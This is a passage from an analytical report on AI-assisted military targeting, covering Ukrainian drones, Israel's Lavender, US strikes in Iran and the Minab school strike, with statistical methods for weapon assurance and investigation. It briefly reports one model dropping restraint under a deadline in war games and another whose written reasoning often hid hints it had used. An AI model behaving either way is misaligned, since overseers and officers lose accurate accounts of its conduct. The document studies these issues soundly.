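It is less clear how often drones in Ukraine choose what to attack. The dispute centres on the Hornet, a drone that Ukraine uses against supply vehicles far behind the front. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) relays a BBC report that quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes. He says Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and then use AI to direct them onto Russian targets "as they find them". If he is right, the drone chooses which vehicle to attack within the area a commander has chosen.

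*Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, an August 2026 Dnes.bg article relaying Business Insider, gives a different impression. It lists the Hornet among drones with target lock, which lets a drone continue an attack when its link fails. It also says that the Hornet communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal and that people still largely control the choice of targets in Ukraine. Both accounts could be true if operators confirm targets while the link works and the drone searches alone when it does not. Neither gives the number of attacks in which no person had seen the target.

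In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. In September 2026, an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* also expected operators to remain necessary, but he described a drone that searches for its target alone if it loses contact after an operator has guided it to an area. He warned that navigation errors on a long flight could make such a drone dangerous to civilians or friendly troops.

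In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones it had smuggled nearby in lorries and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine says some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along their planned routes, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the airbases and planned the routes, so the drones had little opportunity to pick the wrong kind of target.

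The drones can make many more mistakes on a road that civilians share with army lorries. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a person, but not a soldier from a civilian or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. She blamed this partly on training data from cheap analogue cameras. One Ukrainian targeting kit, ZIR, can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and infantry. That could help it avoid civilian vehicles, but armies also drive ordinary minivans, and recognising a van does not reveal who is inside.

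President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

### Target recommendations in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used AI to recommend targets while people decided on the attacks. One system, Lavender, listed people it linked to armed groups, and another, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. The most detailed public account of Lavender is an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, which interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

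According to these officers, Lavender at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army authorised wide use of its lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct, which is the source of the often-quoted 10 per cent error rate. The officers also reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

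The army rejected this description and denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. But a database that scores people becomes a recommendation system when officers choose targets by score. The main disagreement is about how much analysts checked each target. Written rules can't show this, because officers can ignore them when they are in a hurry. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would be much better evidence.

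The 10 per cent figure is also uncertain. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 14 per cent because of sampling error alone. The check itself could also be wrong, because staff relied on intelligence to decide who was a militant. If 10 per cent of the whole list was wrong, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This number does not show how many of them the army attacked, so it is not a count of wrongful deaths.

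The figure also excludes the people near a target. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* reports that officers were allowed to kill up to 20 civilians in an attack on one junior Hamas member whom Lavender had flagged. If the system identified such a man correctly and the strike killed 20 of his neighbours, the check would record no error. Most of the civilian deaths in such strikes could therefore occur even if every name on the list were correct.

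Israeli officers have given detailed, firsthand accounts of approving targets they had not verified. But these accounts are anonymous, and the public has neither the sample of names nor the records of the strikes. The article therefore goes too far when it calls the Israeli case the best forensically documented example of this practice.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in 2026. The command credited AI-assisted systems with making this pace possible, according to Responsible Statecraft. This claim about speed comes from the force that carried out the attacks, and it does not show how many of the targets an AI system had proposed or how many of the strikes were mistakes.

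A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Responsible Statecraft concludes that people cannot verify targets at that rate, but this depends on how many people are checking. If 20 officers each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have about 14 minutes for each target, and 100 officers would have 72 minutes. Analysts may also have checked some targets before the war began, since airfields and missile bases do not move, though a target checked months earlier may have changed its use. Proper checks were therefore possible with enough staff, but this calculation doesn't show that they took place.

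The systems' exact role is also uncertain. An AI system might find a new target in satellite images, rank targets that people had already chosen, or match each target with an available aircraft. An error in the first task could lead to an attack on a civilian building, while an error in the third might only waste a flight. Oliverio's reporting links the wider debate about AI targeting to the deadly strike on a school in Minab, but that link alone does not show what part, if any, an AI system played.

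### The cases side by side

| Case | Degree of autonomy | Number of engagements | Known errors | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Iraq, 2003 | Automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it | 11 by American units | 2 friendly aircraft shot down, 3 crew killed | Good: official inquiries, though the full reports are classified |
| Drones with target lock, Ukraine | A person selects the target and software completes the attack | No total; over 1,000 combat flights for one model by spring 2025 | No count of wrongful engagements; about 20–30% reportedly miss | Weak: interviews with users and manufacturers |
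| Drones sent to search an area, Ukraine | Disputed; some may select targets after losing contact | Unknown | No count | Weak: expert comments and Ukraine's own statements |
| Lavender, Gaza | Recommends people; officers approve attacks | As many as 37,000 people marked; number attacked unknown | About 10% of a checked sample wrongly identified | Moderate to weak: detailed but anonymous testimony, which the army disputes |
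| AI-assisted targeting, Iran, 2026 | Supports targeting; exact role unclear | Over 1,000 targets in 24 hours; share involving AI unknown | No count given with the total | Weak: the attacking force's own claim |

The error rates in the table cannot be used to rank these systems, because they measure different things. Patriot's 18 per cent is the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft, Lavender's 10 per cent is the share of names that were wrong, and the Ukrainian figure is the share of drones that missed. The cases also do not show whether a human in the loop prevents wrongful engagements, since there is no count of how many happened with or without one.

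Patriot's errors are the best known largely because they killed American and British aircrew, whose own forces knew at once that they were missing and whose governments had a reason to find out why. When a strike on an enemy town kills a civilian, the attacker has no missing person to account for and may list the strike as a success until a journalist, a relative or an investigator proves otherwise. The official record of a system that mostly endangers the other side's civilians can therefore greatly understate its errors.

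The Patriot case is also technically the least similar to the newer systems. It is good evidence that crews can trust a machine too much after a success and that a hurried safeguard can fail, but it provides no estimate of how often a neural network on a drone will mistake a tractor for a tank.

None of these cases is a public record of a frontier model choosing and attacking targets without human approval. Patriot is much older than such models, and Lavender is a scoring system. The Ukrainian drones use small vision networks that run on cheap onboard computers, and some complete modules cost $50 to $100. Frontier models run in data centres, which a drone cannot reach once its link is jammed. The American military reportedly used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran, but this could mean anything from summarising reports to proposing targets, and is not evidence that a model launched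 an attack. Secret uses would not appear in any of these accounts, so they remain possible.

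## What a combat record says about the next mission

No armed force has published reliable counts of both the engagements and the errors of a weapon with learned target recognition, so this section uses an invented record to show how much a commander could conclude from such counts. Suppose the hypothetical drone that hunts armoured vehicles has entered service in the desert, where operators can usually watch it and stop an attack. It has completed 200 engagements, and the army knows of none that were wrongful. A commander now wants to use it for about 20 more.

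### From 200 engagements to the next 20

The commander does not know p, the drone's true rate of wrongful engagements. She can start by treating every value of p from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each clean engagement then makes the high values less plausible. After n clean engagements, the plausibility of each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next k engagements are all clean is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all values of p, weighted by their plausibility, which comes to

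(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

For the next 20 engagements this is 201/221, or 91 per cent. For the next 200 it is 201/401, or 50 per cent.

A drone that errs on average once in every 200 engagements still has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 200 without an error, so a clean record of that length is weaker evidence of safety than some people assume. Strigini (2021), who studies software reliability at City, University of London, makes the general point that operational testing alone cannot give confidence in safety over a longer period of future use. He notes that this was already known, citing a paper he co-wrote in 1993.

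The uniform prior is too pessimistic for this drone. Before the first engagement, it implies only a 5 per cent chance that the drone would complete 20 without an error, and no army would field a weapon it thought that unreliable. If the army could also give 299 error-free test trials the same weight as combat engagements, the 91 per cent would rise to 96. But the calculation also makes assumptions that favour the drone and rarely hold in war.

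### When the next mission is different

Suppose the next 20 engagements are in farmland, with tractors, hedges and tanks under netting. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests during development, warns that black-box software or AI components make performance in untested scenarios unknown. The desert record still provides some evidence, because the drone has the same camera and is looking for some of the same vehicles.

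One way to use it is to count each desert engagement as a fraction a of an engagement. Statisticians call this a power prior, because it raises (1 − p)ⁿ to the power a. The chance of k clean engagements becomes

(an + 1) / (an + k + 1)

| Weight of each past engagement (a) | What 200 engagements count as | Chance that the next 20 are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 91% |
| 1/2 | 100 | 83% |
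| 1/4 | 50 | 72% |
| 1/10 | 20 | 51% |
| 0 | 0 | 5% |

Nobody can calculate from the desert record alone how much weight to give it when judging a mission in farmland. One honest officer might choose a half and another a tenth, and they would reach very different conclusions about the same mission. The army should therefore set the weight before anyone works out the result, and write down which differences between desert and farmland it based the weight on.

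Testing the drone on farmland would help much more than arguing about how much weight to give its desert record. If it completes 30 clean trials on farmland and the army counts them in full, the 51 per cent rises to 72. If each desert engagement counts for one tenth as much, the same increase would require 300 more clean engagements there.

Discounting also has a weakness, because it moves the estimate back towards whatever the army believed before the drone saw combat. With a uniform prior, that makes the army more cautious. But if the army had been nearly certain that the drone was safe, discounting the record would hardly change its view, even though farmland might be far more dangerous than the desert.

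### Errors that nobody discovers

Seen from the air, a burnt-out lorry can look much like a burnt-out armoured car, so a wrongful engagement may go unnoticed. If only a quarter of wrongful engagements come to light, a drone's known error rate will be a quarter of its true rate. If none of 200 engagements is known to be wrongful, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 1.5 per cent for the known rate and about 6 per cent for the true rate, which would mean about 12 wrongful engagements among the 200. Allowing for undetected errors also lowers the chance that none of the next 20 engagements is wrongful from 91 to about 71 per cent, even if the mission is in the same desert.

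An army that never investigates its strikes will have a clean record whatever its weapons do. The share of errors it discovers therefore matters as much as the number of engagements, and the army has to estimate that share. The most direct way is to pick 50 of the 200 engagements at random and investigate them so thoroughly that an error would almost certainly come to light. If all 50 prove clean, the upper limit on the error rate is about 6 per cent, the same as for 200 apparently clean engagements when three errors out of four go unnoticed.

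The choice of which strikes to inspect has to be random, because a unit that selects its own will tend to offer the clearest ones. Even then, investigators may be unable to reach places the enemy holds. If the drone makes more mistakes there, the strikes investigators can inspect will make it look safer than it is.

### When every drone makes the same mistake

This drone destroys itself when it attacks, so none of the 200 drones in the record still exists. The army can apply their record to a new drone only because the new drone runs the same software. A human soldier's good record, by contrast, is weak evidence about the recruit who replaces him.

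The disadvantage of identical software is that every drone can fail at once. Suppose the 200 engagements took place on ten days, 20 to a day, and that some combination of light and dust would make every drone mistake lorries for armoured vehicles. The record is then closer to ten trials than to 200. The chance that the next day's mission will be clean is 11/12, or 92 per cent, which is almost the same as before. But a mission that goes wrong will now include 20 wrongful engagements, where independent errors would usually produce one. The average number of wrongful engagements per mission rises from 0.1 to 1.7.

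Real errors probably lie between these extremes, because the drones view different vehicles from different angles. If there is time, a commander can limit the damage by launching a few drones first and checking what they hit before sending the rest.

Richard and colleagues raise the same concern about fleets of AI agents built on one or two underlying models, and suggest buying from more than one supplier. This would help only if the suppliers' networks failed in different ways, and networks trained on similar pictures might not. Each network would also have a shorter record. If two networks had each made 100 of the engagements, each would have an 83 per cent chance of making 20 more clean ones.

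### Enemies that adapt and software that changes

Simpson argues that training with an AI system many times reduces a commander's need to take its performance on trust but does not remove it. In training, troops do not face their actual enemy, who will change tactics and equipment in response to theirs. The need for trust therefore returns throughout a campaign. Simpson is writing about systems that recommend courses of action, whose value depends on how well they predict the enemy, but the point applies to the drone too. Its success gives enemy crews a strong reason to disguise their vehicles, so a good record can make the next mission less like the earlier ones.

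The army could give older results less weight. Suppose the drone made 50 attacks a month for four months, and the army halves the weight of a result for each month that has passed. The 200 attacks then count as about 94, and the chance that the next 20 will all be clean falls to 83 per cent. This steady reduction suits gradual change, but it would be far too slow if the enemy covered all its tanks with a new netting overnight. In that case, the army should reduce the weight of all the older results at once.

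The drone's own software also changes. If engineers retrain the drone's network every two weeks, each version will make only about 25 attacks before another replaces it. The chance of 20 more clean engagements, judged only on the latest version's record, never gets above 57 per cent, however long the drone has been in service.

To justify counting the earlier versions' results as well, the army has to show that the new version behaves like them. Richard and colleagues describe a method for AI agents that could be adapted to the drone. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the certified system, give it a sample of the data the current system receives on missions, and compare what the two do. The army could run recordings of all 200 engagements through the old and new networks. If the new network targeted a civilian lorry that the old one had ignored, engineers would know before anyone died. If the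 two networks' outputs matched throughout, the army would have a reason to give the old results more weight. But the recordings contain only scenes from past missions, and they cannot show what would have happened if the new version had turned a different way.

### When commanders choose easy missions

A sensible commander first uses a new weapon where it can do little harm. If 190 of the 200 engagements took place in empty desert and only ten near villages, the overall record is weak evidence of how the weapon will perform near villages. Based on those ten alone, the chance that another 20 engagements near villages would all be clean is 11/31, or 35 per cent.

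Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises simple safety estimates for driverless cars because they treat all miles alike. A car that has driven only on motorways in light traffic will have fewer accidents than one that has spent an unusually long time in difficult conditions. Assessors sometimes defend such estimates by assuming that the recorded miles are typical of future ones, which Popov calls a strong assumption that is difficult to justify and even harder to enforce. His own model gives each set of conditions its own accident rate and treats the share of driving in each as uncertain.

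With a model like this, a clean record can raise the expected error rate, as Popov found in some of his examples. Suppose an army expects the drone to err in 1 per cent of attacks in open desert and 10 per cent near villages, and expects a tenth of its attacks to be near villages. The expected rate overall is then 1.9 per cent. In the first month the drone makes 20 clean attacks, 12 of them near villages. The army might lower its estimated error rate near villages to 6 per cent and raise the share of attacks it expects there to 40 per cent. The overall rate becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6, or 3 per cent. It rises even though the drone has done better than expected, because the army now expects more attacks near villages, where errors are more likely.

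The number of engagements can overstate how many chances a drone has had to make a particular mistake. If a drone with 200 engagements in the desert encountered only 30 civilian vehicles and spared them all, it has had only 30 chances to attack one wrongly. If it then encounters 100 in farmland, the chance that it spares them all is 31/131, or 24 per cent, and lower still if the new conditions make it less reliable.

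The operators may have improved the record as well. Suppose they stopped 15 attacks, and a later review found that six of these would have hit civilian vehicles. The army's record still contains no wrongful attacks, but without the operators the drone would have made 215 attacks, six of them wrongful, a rate of almost 3 per cent. That rate matters a great deal if the enemy is likely to jam the radio link on the next mission, because nobody will be able to stop the drone.

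### What driverless cars can contribute

Developers of driverless cars have long had too little evidence for the claims they want to make. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles to show that accidents are very rare. Popov puts the distance needed to match human drivers at more than tens of millions of miles. Zhao and colleagues propose combining road-test results with what engineers knew about the car before testing, without choosing an overly optimistic prior.

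Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor does not have to say how plausible every possible error rate is. She gives a target rate t and her confidence θ that the system meets it. The method then considers all the priors that fit these numbers and uses the one that leads to the least confidence. If q is the highest error rate the army will accept, and q is above t, then after n clean engagements its confidence that the true rate is no higher than q should be at least

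θ(1 − t)ⁿ / [θ(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

This formula rests on the two least helpful assumptions: that a drone meeting its target only just meets it, and that a drone worse than the army will accept is only slightly worse, which makes it hard to tell from an acceptable one.

Suppose an AI system has a target of one error in 1,000 engagements and an acceptable rate of one in 100. If the engineers were 50 per cent confident beforehand that it met the target, 200 engagements without an error raise the army's confidence that its error rate is acceptable to at least 86 per cent. If the engineers were only 10 per cent confident, the army's confidence rises to at least 40 per cent. If each past engagement counts as only a tenth of one under the new conditions, the same record raises an initial confidence of 50 per cent only to 55 per cent.

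The result therefore depends heavily on the first number, which is hard to defend for an opaque system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance, which makes operational evidence more important. An army would thus have to rely most on its combat record for the weapons it knows least about beforehand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study an easier case in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, where the software is so simple that it might never fail in a specific environment. Use without failures gradually makes that possibility more credible, but hardly anyone would claim that a large network that recognises vehicles might never fail.

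The method is also conservative only about the prior. Popov shows that it can still be too optimistic if conditions vary, because it treats all miles as the same. His examples are contrived, so they prove that this can happen but don't show how often it does. The problem is likely to be worse for a weapon, because an enemy, unlike bad weather, looks for weaknesses. Mistaken strikes are also easier to overlook than car crashes on public roads, because the victims may be where no investigator can go.

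### Why a soldier's record is different

Armies promote soldiers on records much shorter than 200 engagements. Suppose a car fails to stop at a checkpoint, and a sergeant who thinks it may carry a bomb holds his fire because he has seen children in the back. His officers will reasonably expect him to be careful when he searches a house, even if they have never seen him search one. They are inferring something about his character. He put himself in danger, which suggests that he cares about civilians and is not merely following a habit. Roff and Danks had this kind of inference in mind when they described the trust between soldiers.

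A driving licence depends on a similar inference. As London and Danks explain in *Regulating Autonomous Systems*, examiners test a learner's knowledge, watch her on a simple course, and then assume she has the abilities she will need on roads she has never seen. London and Danks argue that no regulatory system can assess whether a vehicle can do a driver's job in vague or unknown contexts.

Even a person's combat record is far from a certain guide to how he will behave on the next mission. An exhausted soldier who has just lost a friend may do things that nobody would have predicted from his record, and officers who rely on character alone will sometimes be wrong. But officers at least have some idea of what could change a soldier's behaviour.

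For the drone, the same record can fit several explanations that lead to different predictions. Perhaps its network recognises armoured vehicles by their shape. Perhaps it responds to large, hot engines. In a desert where nearly all the large, hot engines belong to armoured vehicles, both explanations predict a clean record. Each new result changes the odds between them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if it uses shape / chance of the result if it uses heat)

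The drone would almost certainly attack a tank whether it recognises tanks by shape or by heat, so each attack on a tank hardly changes the odds between the two. Even after two hundred such attacks, the odds are about the same. But suppose the drone does not attack a tractor with a hot engine. The chance of this might be 99 per cent if it uses shape and only 10 per cent if it uses heat, so that single result multiplies the odds in favour of shape by almost ten.

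We can therefore infer something like character from a trained system's combat record, but the variety of situations in the record matters more than its length. A drone that has correctly spared tractors, buses and ambulances at different times of day has shown a more general ability than one that has attacked 1,000 tanks on open sand. Limits that engineers wrote in ordinary code, such as the search area, also carry over to new places.

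A frontier model can look more like a person with a character, because it gives reasons and often behaves consistently across many subjects. An officer may therefore infer too much from its past behavior. In Payne's war games, for example, GPT-5.2 stopped being restrained once it faced a deadline. The officer would at least have suspected that pressure could change how a person behaves, but she may not know which changes in a situation to worry about with a model.

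### What one serious error shows

If the drone's 200th engagement had been wrongful, the same calculation would lower the chance that the next 20 are all clean from 91 to 83 per cent. This modest drop is right if errors are unrelated accidents, but the cause of the error matters much more than the number of errors.

If the drone attacked a horsebox because its network takes any long, high-sided vehicle for an armoured carrier, it will probably attack most of the horseboxes it meets, and it should be kept out of farmland altogether. Its error rate in the desert was low only because there was one horsebox there. If instead a soldier typed in the wrong search area and the drone attacked an ally's tank, the network may have worked perfectly. Better training for soldiers or a clearer screen could prevent such mistakes, which are weak evidence of how the drone would perform on farmland.

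If engineers repair the fault, the army will want to know whether it can disregard the horsebox error. It cannot drop that error and keep the 199 clean engagements. If the repair produced a new network, the error and the clean results all came from the old one, so the army has to discount them all for the same reason and then add the results of new trials.

To test the repair, engineers should first reproduce the error by giving the old network the recorded scene. They can then change one thing at a time, such as the vehicle's height, the shadows or the engine temperature, to find out what triggers the error. The new network's success on the same tests means little until they have done this. If it handles only the original recording correctly, it may have learned just about that particular horsebox. An upgrade may also fail to fix the problem. Hawley reported that tests of Patriot's upgraded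 software still produced incidents like the shootdowns of 2003.

Errors that killed nobody deserve the same treatment as fatal ones. An operator who stops a drone as it dives at a school bus has found the same fault that an investigator would have found by examining the wreck. Near misses are probably more common than deaths, so an army that records them will learn about a general fault sooner.

### Licences that widen with evidence and lapse after changes

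A commander shouldn't have to do all these calculations before every mission. An alternative is to license the system for particular missions and extend the licence as evidence accumulates. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) sets out how this could work. Tate, Grier and colleagues wrote it at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research centre, for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Richard and colleagues drew on it when they divided a case into claims, evidence and argument.

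Tate and colleagues start from the driving licence, which allows someone to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes. A bus or a motorcycle requires a separate licence. A licence shows that an authority has enough assurance about the driver for that purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that the driver will never crash. Similarly, the authority would license an autonomous system for a set of missions in a set of environments, under a stated way of operating. In many cases it would license the machine together with the people who work with it.

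Under one proposal, a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route would be licensed in stages. High winds push the drone off course and make it misjudge its speed, so it may hit trees or buildings. Its first licence would cover light winds over flat ground. Later licences would cover either stronger winds or ground with obstacles, but not both. It would receive a general licence only after those stages. Supervision can be staged the same way, with one licence for close human control and another for full autonomy. Success under close control would count as some evidence that the drone would succeed with full autonomy.

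To decide whether the drone has behaved correctly, testers need a standard that does not come from the drone, which Tate and colleagues call an oracle. It can be as simple as a rule that airspeed must stay within 3 per cent of a set value. For a weapon, the hard part is creating an oracle for targets, because someone has to establish independently what each vehicle was.

An army could adapt the scheme to the drone that hunts armoured vehicles. The thresholds here are only illustrative.

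| Licence | Permitted use | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Open desert by day, with an operator who can stop attacks | Trials in those conditions and the senior review |
| B | Open desert by day, with no operator | 299 thoroughly investigated decisions to attack under licence A, none of them wrongful, including attacks that operators stopped |
| C | Either farmland by day or desert at dusk, with an operator | Trials in the new condition, with many civilian vehicles present |
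| D | Farmland by day, with no operator | 299 clean decisions in farmland, investigated in the same way |

The drone's 200 engagements would not qualify it for licence B, even if investigators had checked every one, because the upper limit on its error rate would still be about 1.5 per cent. They would be a good reason to let it keep licence A.

The army can gather some of the evidence without attacking anyone. It could fly the drone without a warhead over farmland, record which vehicles it would have chosen to attack, and have people establish what they were. This would avoid the risk of testing an armed drone there.

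A licence also needs expiry conditions. Licence B might lapse if engineers retrain the network or replace the camera, if the enemy adopts a new disguise, if anyone discovers a wrongful engagement, or after six months. Tate and colleagues call for periodic recertification of systems that learn, and expect that testing them may never really finish. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, officials have to decide after a change whether the new conditions "substantially differ" from the approved ones. Setting the limits in advance would leave less room to argue about this when a commander is impatient.

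A licence that lapses when a drone is retrained could get soldiers killed, because an army needs to retrain its drones most urgently when the enemy has just changed its camouflage. Instead of grounding the drone, the army could fall back on a narrower licence that again requires an operator to watch it. Richard and colleagues mention another option, a plan that authorises a limited range of changes beforehand, as American regulators allow for some medical devices. This could work for a new map, but it is less convincing for retraining, because only new tests can show how retraining has changed the drone's behaviour.

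Nobody yet knows where to set many of these limits. For Richard and colleagues, a primary unresolved question is how much a system's behaviour must change before the army should test it again. Tate and colleagues admit that they cannot say in advance how to carry out every step, and they list testing learning systems after they enter service as an area that needs research. There is also an organisational problem, since a later IDA brief describes the defence bodies responsible for safety as certifying systems without being well integrated into their development or other testing. If those bodies see the drone only at the end, they will have little influence over what the army records about it.

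### What a record must contain

Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, works backwards from the argument an authority will need to accept, through the evidence for it, to the measurements and instruments that can supply that evidence. An army that wants to use combat results in this way has to decide what to record before the first engagement. To count as evidence of fitness for a new mission, the record should contain:

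- the exact version of the software in every engagement, and the date and purpose of each change
- every decision to attack, including misses, attacks that operators stopped and attacks the system broke off itself
- the place, light, weather, jamming and type of target, with any disguise the enemy was using
- the number and kinds of civilians and civilian vehicles the system encountered and spared
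- the missions commanders refused to give it, and their reasons
- the sensor recordings, so that engineers can repeat an error and compare versions
- the dates and shared sources of data that could have made several engagements go wrong together
- the method investigators used to establish what each target was, the share of engagements they chose at random, and an estimate of how many errors they would have missed
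- every known error and near miss, with its cause if anyone has found it, and the tests that followed any repair
- a comparison between the recorded conditions and those expected on the next mission, with the discount for the differences fixed before anyone calculates the result.

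## How a wrongful killing is investigated and judged in law

When a strike may have killed the wrong people, the armed force that carried it out usually investigates first, because it holds the recordings, software and orders. Courts and disciplinary bodies can then consider whether anyone broke the law, but they depend heavily on the evidence the first investigators preserved, particularly if an opaque AI system helped choose the target.

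### The steps of an inquiry

If the hypothetical drone that hunts armoured vehicles destroys a school bus on farmland, investigators first have to establish what it hit. They can compare the drone's last images with satellite pictures, weapon fragments, hospital and burial records, and witness accounts. *Above the Law* (2023) discusses cognitive bias in reading aerial images, using the example of the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten people because US forces believed a white Toyota was carrying a bomb. Investigators who have read the unit's report may see a military vehicle because they expect one, so at least one analyst should study the images without having read the report.

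Evidence about the software can disappear within days. Computers overwrite old logs, and engineers who hear about the bus may retrain the network to fix it. Investigators therefore need copies of the exact network, its settings, any written rules and whatever the operator's screen displayed. They should also record a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one weight. If a supplier runs the model on its own servers, the army needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep old versions.

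The investigators then reconstruct what the system received. For the drone, this means its images, position and search area. A decision-support system may have drawn on more than 100 sources, some of which have changed since the strike, so today's database may show a corrected entry instead of the one the system used.

After investigators run the preserved software on the reconstructed data, they identify the people who approved the drone for service, sent it on this mission, and approved the attack or could have stopped it. They need to know which test results and warnings each person had seen and how long each had to decide. If officials approved the drone only for use in the desert, the commander who sent it to farmland has more to explain than those officials.

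### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Running the same network on the same data does not always produce the same output. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On a computer that keeps three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but the chips that run large networks add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when a score of 0.8999 means no attack and 0.9001 means an attack.

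Language models vary much more, as they did in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, because they usually choose each word partly at random. If an agent keeps a memory, investigators also have to restore everything it had stored before the strike.

They can deal with chance by running the system many times. If the drone attacks the bus in 620 of 1,000 reruns, engineers can reproduce the fault and look for its cause. If it attacks in only three, the real attack may have been a rare event, or the log may be missing something important, such as a flash of glare. Say the investigators had put the chance of such an omission at 5 per cent, and thought that the drone would attack half the time if they could restore the missing data. The odds that something is missing are now

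(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.003) ≈ 8.8

which is a probability of about 90 per cent. A rerun that fails to reproduce the attack may therefore be better evidence of an incomplete log than of a sound drone.

The reasons a language model writes may not be the ones that produced its output, but they show what the officer read, which matters when a court judges her conduct. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints to the answers in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose their reasons more often. Investigators can also test a stated reason directly. If the model wrote that it had flagged a building because of the aerials on its roof, they can run it repeatedly on the picture with and without the aerials. If it flags the building just as often without them, the aerials were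 not decisive.

### What happened at Minab

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab while classes were in session. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there has been no final count.

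Accounts of the attack also differ on the number and timing of the strikes. Bloomberg describes two missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) describes three in rapid succession, the second of which reportedly hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the children. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) carried a report of two strikes about 40 minutes apart. The interval matters legally because 40 minutes might have been long enough for someone to see the children and cancel the next missile.

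The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Just Security, it became separate between 2013 and 2016, with its own fence, public entrances and brightly painted walls. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it as military, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that label without checking it against recent images. Bloomberg found that an analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

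A United Nations fact-finding mission gave a somewhat different explanation, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It concluded that the United States had relied, without adequate verification, on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both explanations could be true, but an inquiry would look at whoever maintained the database under the first and whoever reported the commander's presence under the second.

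AI's role is less certain. Writing in March in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Bo (2026) judged from early New York Times reporting that human error was the key factor. She thought that Claude, which supported the wider campaign through the Maven Smart System, was unlikely to have been the primary cause of this strike. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* describes a similar internal finding, but doubts that anyone can neatly separate human error from the software that shapes how officers see intelligence.

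In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. The school was in Maven under its old label, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, but it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

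The known error was in a database entry that people could read, and none of these accounts describes a neural network mistaking a picture of a school for a naval base. An explanation from Maven might only have repeated that the building was a Revolutionary Guard facility, which could have reassured an officer. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures without creating the faulty intelligence. This fits the published evidence better than the claim that AI chose the school by mistake. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven reduced much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, so people had less time to notice an old error.

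Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials said such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

### Who investigated and what they published

Within days, American investigators thought that US forces were probably responsible, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Central Command then ordered a formal investigation under a general from outside the command. The general had some independence, although the command under investigation had made the appointment. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

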